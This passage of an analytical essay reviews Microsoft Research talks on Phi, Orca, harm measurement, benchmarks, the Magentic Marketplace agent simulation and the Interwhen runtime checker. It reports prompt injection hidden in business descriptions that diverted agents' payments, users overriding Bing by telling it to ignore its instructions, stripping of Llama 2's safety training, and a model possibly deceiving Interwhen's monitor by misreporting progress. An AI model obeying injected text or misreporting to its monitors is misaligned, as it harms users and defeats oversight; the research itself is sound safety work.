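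*LNE-Blocking* (2025) gives the doubters some support. The method steers a model away from its most confident wording, so that it can't recite a memorised answer, and estimates its real ability from the answers it gives instead. Phi-1 had scored over 50% on HumanEval, against about 35% for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, which is six times its size and came out a year later. After the correction, Phi-1's score was 25% below its published one, a much bigger gap than for the Llama models. The researchers called overfitting, in which a model fits its training material too closely to do as well on new problems, "a plausible concern". Their caution is appropriate because the method could also penalise a model whose confidence reflects real ability.

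Microsoft's best reply came with a later model, Phi-4. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a better process for removing test questions from the training data than the one used for earlier Phi models. In the team's tests, Phi-4 also beat some much larger models on American school mathematics contests from November 2024, which were too recent to be in its training data. This is good evidence that carefully chosen data can make a small model strong at mathematics, but it doesn't show whether the scores behind Bubeck's figure were sound, because he was talking about earlier models.

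### Withholding Orca, pausing AI and releasing models

When Llorens asked about safety, Awadallah said that his team had wanted other researchers to build on the first Orca model but never released it, because nobody had yet worked out what a safe release required. The team then helped the company develop a release process, which he described as no less rigorous than the one for products, though they were still learning how to measure safety. Licensing may also have contributed to the delay. Orca was built on Meta's LLaMA, and according to the Orca paper, the team was working with lawyers on a release.

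Kamar then argued that there "cannot be any camps" for stopping AI or for going as fast as possible, because responsibility should be part of innovation.

People who want a pause can answer that responsible development needs methods that may not exist yet. If nobody knows how to make a much more capable system safe, putting responsible people on the team that builds it doesn't help much, and only more time does. The non-profit Future of Life Institute made this argument in March 2023 when it called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its open letter cited the Sparks paper, which Kamar had co-written. There is also a practical difficulty, since Montgomery's meeting suggests that companies tend to set caution aside when it conflicts with a launch date.

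Kamar might reply that the Orca team did hold back a model until it had a process, and that a pause would only restrain the companies that agreed to it. The second point is serious. But withholding Orca was fairly easy, since it was a research model with no customers waiting for it. Her position would be more convincing with an example of Microsoft delaying an important product for the same reason.

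She also argued that releasing models openly makes AI safer. Most models that could reason as well as Phi and Orca were much larger and "black boxes" to outside researchers. Academics could study a downloadable model to learn why its reasoning improved and how to reduce its biases and errors. Awadallah said AutoGen's users were already contributing safety ideas, such as adding an agent to check that the others stayed within the rules.

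A company can't recall an openly released model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safety training. In October 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed it from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Supporters of open release reply that a model should be judged by how much harm it adds to what people can already do with a search engine. A model as small as Phi-2 adds very little, so Kamar was right about the models she was discussing, but her argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

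The openness was also incomplete. Kamar said "we release them" of Phi, Orca and AutoGen, minutes after Awadallah had explained why the first Orca stayed private. Outsiders could download Phi but not its training data, which they needed to settle the dispute about contamination. Bubeck said Phi was reaching "a million people", but he based this on nearly a million downloads, and one person or automated program can download a model many times.

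Microsoft gave outsiders access in a more controlled way. In *Research Forum Closing Remarks and Announcements*, Llorens (2024) said that the company's grants were supporting nearly 200 projects at 80 research institutions by letting academics use leading models through its cloud service. Microsoft can withdraw this kind of access if something goes wrong, but it also decides who gets it. Microsoft Research has since followed the scheme with a programme on agents.

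Llorens also announced the first AI & Society Fellows, who would work with MSR on questions that cross disciplines. One of them, Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed of the University of Toronto, planned to study image generators with artists and designers in Bangladesh. These tools learn mostly from Western pictures and often produce Western-looking results. Ahmed wanted to find out where they fail and work with local people to fix them.

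### What became of the lab

Bubeck left Microsoft for OpenAI nine months after the panel. He had led Microsoft's work on small language models, according to Bass (2024). Microsoft said he was leaving to further his work on AGI, in a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *Microsoft VP of AI research leaves to join OpenAI* (2024). Before Phi, he had been known for an argument in favour of larger networks. He and Mark Sellke of Harvard had proved that a network needs far more parameters to fit its data smoothly than to fit it at all. GeekWire reported that their paper helped persuade Microsoft's leaders to spend billions more on computing. Asked whether it was in effect outsourcing long-term AI research to OpenAI, Microsoft said it saw no such risk.

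The AI Frontiers lab moved to Microsoft AI in September 2026. In a 14 September update on the lab's page, Microsoft Research said the lab would pursue "our same goal" of research on agents and models there, and called Microsoft AI "a natural fit". The page lists the lab's main products, including Phi, AutoGen and Fara, a model that operates a computer.

John Langford, one of the lab's founders, disagrees. In *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026), he wrote that he and others started the lab because a single researcher with a clever idea could no longer compete with large, well-supported groups. It had about 50 people and was often short of computing power, but he thought it was succeeding. He blames the leaders who came to Microsoft AI from the start-up Inflection. He describes their philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He has left Microsoft and wrote that every other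 member of the founding leadership team seemed to have reached a similar conclusion.

Langford has a stake in the dispute, since the work he thinks Microsoft AI undervalued includes his own. But he admits that bigger models are generally better and that money spent on size brings more predictable returns. He objects that the new leaders have given up on the alternative. He points to the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a design he co-developed, and to experiments at ByteDance which suggest that a variant could match a model twice its size. The original paper's results are more modest, with billion-parameter models doing about as well as standard ones trained on roughly 50% more text, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). That saving would be very valuable if it held for the largest models, which Microsoft AI has the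 computing power to test.

His account of the new leadership may also be too simple. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, interviewed Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team. Farhadi came from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, rather than from Inflection. He described a long-term mission of self-sufficiency, in which Microsoft builds its own leading models. That goal would explain an emphasis on scale, but it doesn't require abandoning research.

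The two accounts of the lab can both be largely true. EconoTimes notes that the lab's page still lists Kamar as director, and that Langford may have meant only the original group when he called the lab "over". Microsoft can keep the lab's name and projects after most of the founders have gone. Its statement is nearly two months older than Langford's post, so it can't show who stayed. The route from research to products seems to have failed, at least for Langford. On the panel, Llorens had expected the lab to provide "a more coherent channel" between the two. Langford says he couldn't get his ideas seriously considered even inside Microsoft AI, which is one reason he didn't go back to MSR.

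Lee is also leaving Microsoft after 16 years. In *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, he told Herrera (2026) that he will advise the racing team on AI.

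## Studies of harms, tests and agents presented in the two series

Hanna Wallach, who manages researchers at Microsoft Research in New York and studies fairness in AI, heard about GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, when Aether, Microsoft's AI ethics committee, was starting a quick review of an early version. The reviewers found that it reasoned much better than GPT-3 but still produced stereotypes and invented facts. A couple of months later, Wallach became the research lead on harmful content for Bing's new chat feature. Her September 2023 interview in the AI Frontiers series is mostly about how to measure that kind of harm.

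### How to measure a stereotype

Microsoft's rules for responsible AI set out three stages: identifying, measuring and mitigating harms. Red teams, people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, can show that a harm is possible but not how common it is or whether a fix has made it rarer, so Wallach wanted measurements as well.

Her team began by defining each harm, using work from the social sciences and linguistics. Stereotyping, for example, means generalising about a group in a way that supports an unjust social hierarchy. The team then wrote questions with blanks and filled the blanks from word lists. One template asked how to convince a sister that dating a member of some group was wrong. Versions describing the relationship as "sinful" tested for demeaning content, while versions claiming it would expose her to terrorism tested for stereotyping. A few templates could produce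 many questions, each targeting a known harm.

Next, the team had to collect Bing's answers. This was difficult because a harmful reply might come only after several turns of conversation, as early users found.

To score the answers, the team wrote guidelines for human experts, then turned them into instructions for GPT-4 so that it could repeat the scoring on a large scale. It took many revisions before GPT-4 agreed with the experts often enough.

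Wallach did not say how often that was, or how much harmful content Bing produced before and after the fixes. Her description of the method is convincing, but listeners would need those figures to judge how well it worked. Because GPT-4 was used to judge a product built on GPT-4, both could also miss the same harms. The comparison with experts reduces this risk, but only for the kinds of answers the experts saw.

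Bubeck had complained that benchmarks were contaminated and too easy. Wallach objected that many lacked a proper definition of what they measured, grouped quite different harms under "bias" or "toxicity", and didn't account for context. A chatbot can reasonably describe violence when it summarises a film, but it shouldn't threaten the user. Her team found that adapting existing tests to a product was often as much work as starting again.

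Even with a precise definition, somebody has to decide what is acceptable. When Llorens asked about conflicts between society's values and a user's preferences, Wallach said developers should write down what their product may and may not do, then hold the product to those rules. She admitted that this was "kind of skirting the question". A written policy makes the harm measurable, but a product can follow it and still harm people who had no say in the policy.

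Wallach described mitigating harms with filters, hidden instructions to the model, further training on human preferences and warnings in the interface. Early users got past Bing's hidden instructions by telling it to ignore them, so developers usually combine several methods. She said a company can also delay a product or not release it, but she gave no example of Microsoft doing so.

### Nushi's tests of models

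In *Evaluation and Understanding of Foundation Models*, from the first Forum episode, Nushi briefly described her group's tests of foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many uses. One benchmark, KITAB, tests whether a model can meet the conditions in a request, such as listing an author's books from a particular period. Recent models did so only half the time. Another, ToxiGen, measures toxic language about 13 demographic groups.

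Her colleagues also asked image generators for pictures of people in various occupations. For some occupations, a demographic group that does the job in real life didn't appear at all. The study, *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, also looked at everyday scenes such as parks and weddings. When the prompt named no country, the pictures mostly resembled those the models made for the United States and Germany. Ahmed's project with artists in Bangladesh addresses the same problem.

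Nushi said that factual errors went with weak patterns of attention inside the model. *Attention Satisfies* tested this on three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, with more than 40,000 prompts from 11 datasets. Its probe uses attention to predict whether an answer will be wrong, which could allow a system to catch an error early. However, weak attention may predict errors without causing them. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders have for Llama 2 but not for GPT-4.

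The 50% figure describes models from 2023 and is weak evidence about current ones. In *EUREKA*, a later talk, Nushi, Balachandran and Vineet listed benchmark saturation among the practical problems: the best models all score so highly on a test that it no longer separates them. They also wanted to know whether a model's failures stay the same over time, which a single score can't show.

### Lessons from medicine

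In an episode on medicine in Kathleen Sullivan's 2025 series "AI Testing and Evaluation", Daniel Carpenter of Harvard explained how a drug reaches the American market. Companies first give it to healthy people to look for toxic effects. They then try it on people with the disease, often alongside a comparison group. In the third phase, they run a large randomised trial to test whether the drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse approval at the end, so Carpenter called it a "veto player". He thought that without that veto, companies would run fewer randomised trials and doctors would have weaker evidence.

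Timo Minssen of the University of Copenhagen said that under the rules for medical devices, regulators sort devices by risk and manufacturers keep testing them after they go on sale. He thought this later testing was especially important for devices that use AI, because their software can change during use and make them safer or more dangerous.

Chad Atalla, who works on responsible AI at MSR, said that AI evaluation has no equivalent of the third phase. Risk depends on how likely an event is and how much damage it does. Researchers can test for bad behaviour in a laboratory, but they rarely measure its effects on people, which might take years of interviews and questionnaires. Instead, they assume that certain behaviour will lead to certain harm. The FDA makes a similar assumption when it approves a cancer drug for shrinking tumours before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Medical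 researchers can later check whether they did, but AI researchers have few long-term studies to check their assumptions against.

Atalla did not expect such studies to delay individual releases, because they cost too much and take too long. He wanted somebody to fund or require them in the background. This is realistic when companies release new models every few months, but it gives up the power to block a product, which Carpenter considered the reason much of the evidence exists. Microsoft also has an obvious interest in adopting medicine's tests without giving anyone that power.

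Amanda Craig Deckard, from Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, drew the lessons together in the last episode. She contrasted drug regulation, which concentrates on testing before sale, with software security, where companies often pay outsiders to find faults after release. Drug companies don't always carry out the required tests after sale. She wanted AI developers to test both before and after release. She also wanted more tests of finished products, since the same model can be harmless in one setting and risky in another. Her warning that early choices about testing can be hard to reverse is probably the most useful lesson for AI, because its rules are still new.

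### Magentic Marketplace

When Kamar called for tests of whole systems, she had in mind agents that share one task, as in AutoGen. Gagan Bansal, from her lab, studied agents that work for different people and have different goals. He presented the results at the Forum in March 2026, about four months after the paper appeared.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which every customer and every business has an agent. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. In the larger version, 100 customers deal with 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. All the data is synthetic. Each customer wants one to three items, plus one or two extras such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's agent doesn't know at the start which businesses offer them or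 at what price.

The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

An agent's score for a purchase is fit times value, minus the price paid. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, its value is $20, so an agent that finds the right restaurant and pays $9 scores 11. If the customer wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the agent scores −9. Consumer welfare is the sum of the scores for all customers.

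The team ran each experiment five times, with models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the highest possible welfare. All the models did worse with an ordinary word search. The proprietary models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items, because they could ask about the extras. Agents can therefore be useful to customers even in an imperfect market.

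Agents in *Magentic Marketplace* did worse when they had more options. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do. In his talk on the paper, Bansal attributed the decline to agents contacting too few businesses. That may not be the full explanation, because the paper also reports that Gemini contacted every business on its list and did no better as a result. Bansal and colleagues suggest that long lists also fill an agent's context with irrelevant conversations and bring in more bad offers early on.

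Agents tended to take the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, and they hardly ever chose the third. The researchers estimated that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Bansal concluded that "speed beats quality", and that a business would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its offer. This is plausible, but the selection rates alone don't show how often the later offers were better, and a customer loses nothing by accepting the first of three equally good offers.

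The team also let businesses cheat. Some invented awards or reviews, and others warned that their competitors would cause food poisoning. The most aggressive used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the AI in the ordinary text of their business descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost everything. GPT-4o and two of the small open models did badly, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business. Gemini resisted the fake awards but was sometimes manipulated by the stronger prompt injection.

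These are good controlled experiments on a rather simple market. Agents can't learn from a bad meal, and businesses have no reputation to lose, although customers' experience and sellers' reputations both discourage cheating in real markets. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are already old. The design will stay useful longer because anyone can download the software and run it with newer models.

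### Checking an agent while it works

Magentic Marketplace counts agents' mistakes after they happen, while Interwhen, which Amit Sharma presented in May 2026, is designed to catch mistakes before they do any damage. In *Introducing Interwhen*, Lara and Sharma give the example of an agent handling returns for a shop that requires refunds to go to the original method of payment.

Before the agent starts work, a leading language model reads the policy and writes a short program to check each rule. A person can review these programs. While the agent is working, Interwhen regularly takes the facts the programs need from the agent's reasoning or actions. In the shop, these facts are the order, the original payment method and the proposed refund destination. Each program reports that the agent has followed the rule, that the agent has broken it, or that there isn't enough information yet.

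The agent keeps working during a check, so a check that finds nothing wrong adds little delay. If the agent has broken a rule, Interwhen deletes everything the agent wrote after the check began, explains the error and lets the agent continue from there. Actions that change something, such as issuing a refund, have to wait for the result. After five failed corrections, the system gives no answer.

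In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 114 customer service tasks for a telephone company. They used Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, and averaged its score over four attempts. The agent has all the customer's details from the start in the easier version of the tasks, but has to work with a simulated customer in the harder one.

| Checks in use | Easier version | Harder version |
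| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| Rules from the written policy | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| Policy rules, plus rules learned from earlier attempts | 71.1% | Not reported |
| All of these, plus a check that the job is complete | 87.7% | 55.3% |

The overall gain, from 32% to 88%, is very large for a method that doesn't retrain the model, but only ten points of it came from the written policy. The largest part came after the researchers studied some of the agent's attempts and added rules missing from the policy. For example, the policy allowed a customer up to 2 gigabytes of extra data, while the benchmark required exactly 2. Real companies also have unwritten rules, so this kind of revision is useful. But it also fits the system to the benchmark's scoring, so the gain on a new task would probably be smaller at first.

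Sharma said that small models with Interwhen could rival frontier models, but on the telephone tasks they were compared with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the smaller models in their families. Stronger models also seem to have less to gain from Interwhen. On a set of travel bookings, the full GPT-5.4 improved only from 55.0% to 57.7%.

*Interwhen* can guarantee only that an answer passes its checks. Bhat and colleagues now exclude errors in extracting the facts from the "100% soundness" promised in an earlier summary. Those errors were rare in their tests, with none in about 14,600 actions by agents. Missing rules are a bigger problem, because no program can check a rule that nobody wrote down. Vague rules cause over-blocking. On a general safety benchmark, the checks raised the safety score from 49% to as much as 72% but also blocked some harmless actions. Atalla had named over-blocking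 as the measure that AI researchers most neglect.

### Economic change, biosecurity and the risks left out

David Rothschild, an economist at MSR who worked on Magentic Marketplace, spoke in the same Forum episode as Sharma. Lara and Rothschild argue in *Guiding the AI disruption to the Good Place* that AI's main effect will come from how well it teaches, coordinates and deals with other agents, and that test scores are a poor guide to this. They expect agents to make it easier for buyers and sellers to find each other. They worry that a few companies will keep agents inside "walled gardens", where customers can reach only approved businesses, and so prevent most people from sharing the gains. This is a forecast and a policy argument, and Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market, can't test it yet because it lets every agent contact every other.

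In an October 2025 Microsoft Research episode, Eric Horvitz and three guests discussed the Paraphrase Project, in which researchers found a weakness in biosecurity screening and worked with others to fix it.

A year later, *What AI gets wrong and what failure teaches us* (Hughes, 2026) introduced Jennifer Neville's episode on AI's "surprising failures", hosted by Atalla. For example, a 2025 study by Philippe Laban, Neville and colleagues gave language models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over a conversation. Scores were 39% lower on average in the conversations, mainly because the models became less reliable. They often guessed at an answer before they had all the information and then stuck to it. The agents in Bansal's market did something similar when they accepted the first offer.

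These studies cover offensive and false output, unfair treatment of social groups, manipulation by dishonest businesses, damaging mistakes by agents, misuse of biology and economic inequality. None tests for loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a very capable system that acts against their wishes. The subject is also missing from the titles of the twelve latest talks in the Microsoft Research Forum archive, dated December 2025 to May 2026. Those talks are mostly about agents, training methods and practical tools.

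Interwhen comes closest, because it can stop an agent before an irreversible action. But its designers meant it to catch honest mistakes. In their logic puzzles, a copy of the model under test reports on its own progress, and a model could deceive its supervisors by misreporting it. Actions are harder to disguise, since Interwhen reads them directly, but a capable agent might still find a harmful action that no rule forbids. Bansal and colleagues likewise attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes rather than to conflict between an agent's aims and its owner's.

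MSR's researchers knew about the problem. In the first AI Frontiers interview, Bubeck and Llorens discussed systems that might develop goals of their own. Other groups at Microsoft may well study the problem.
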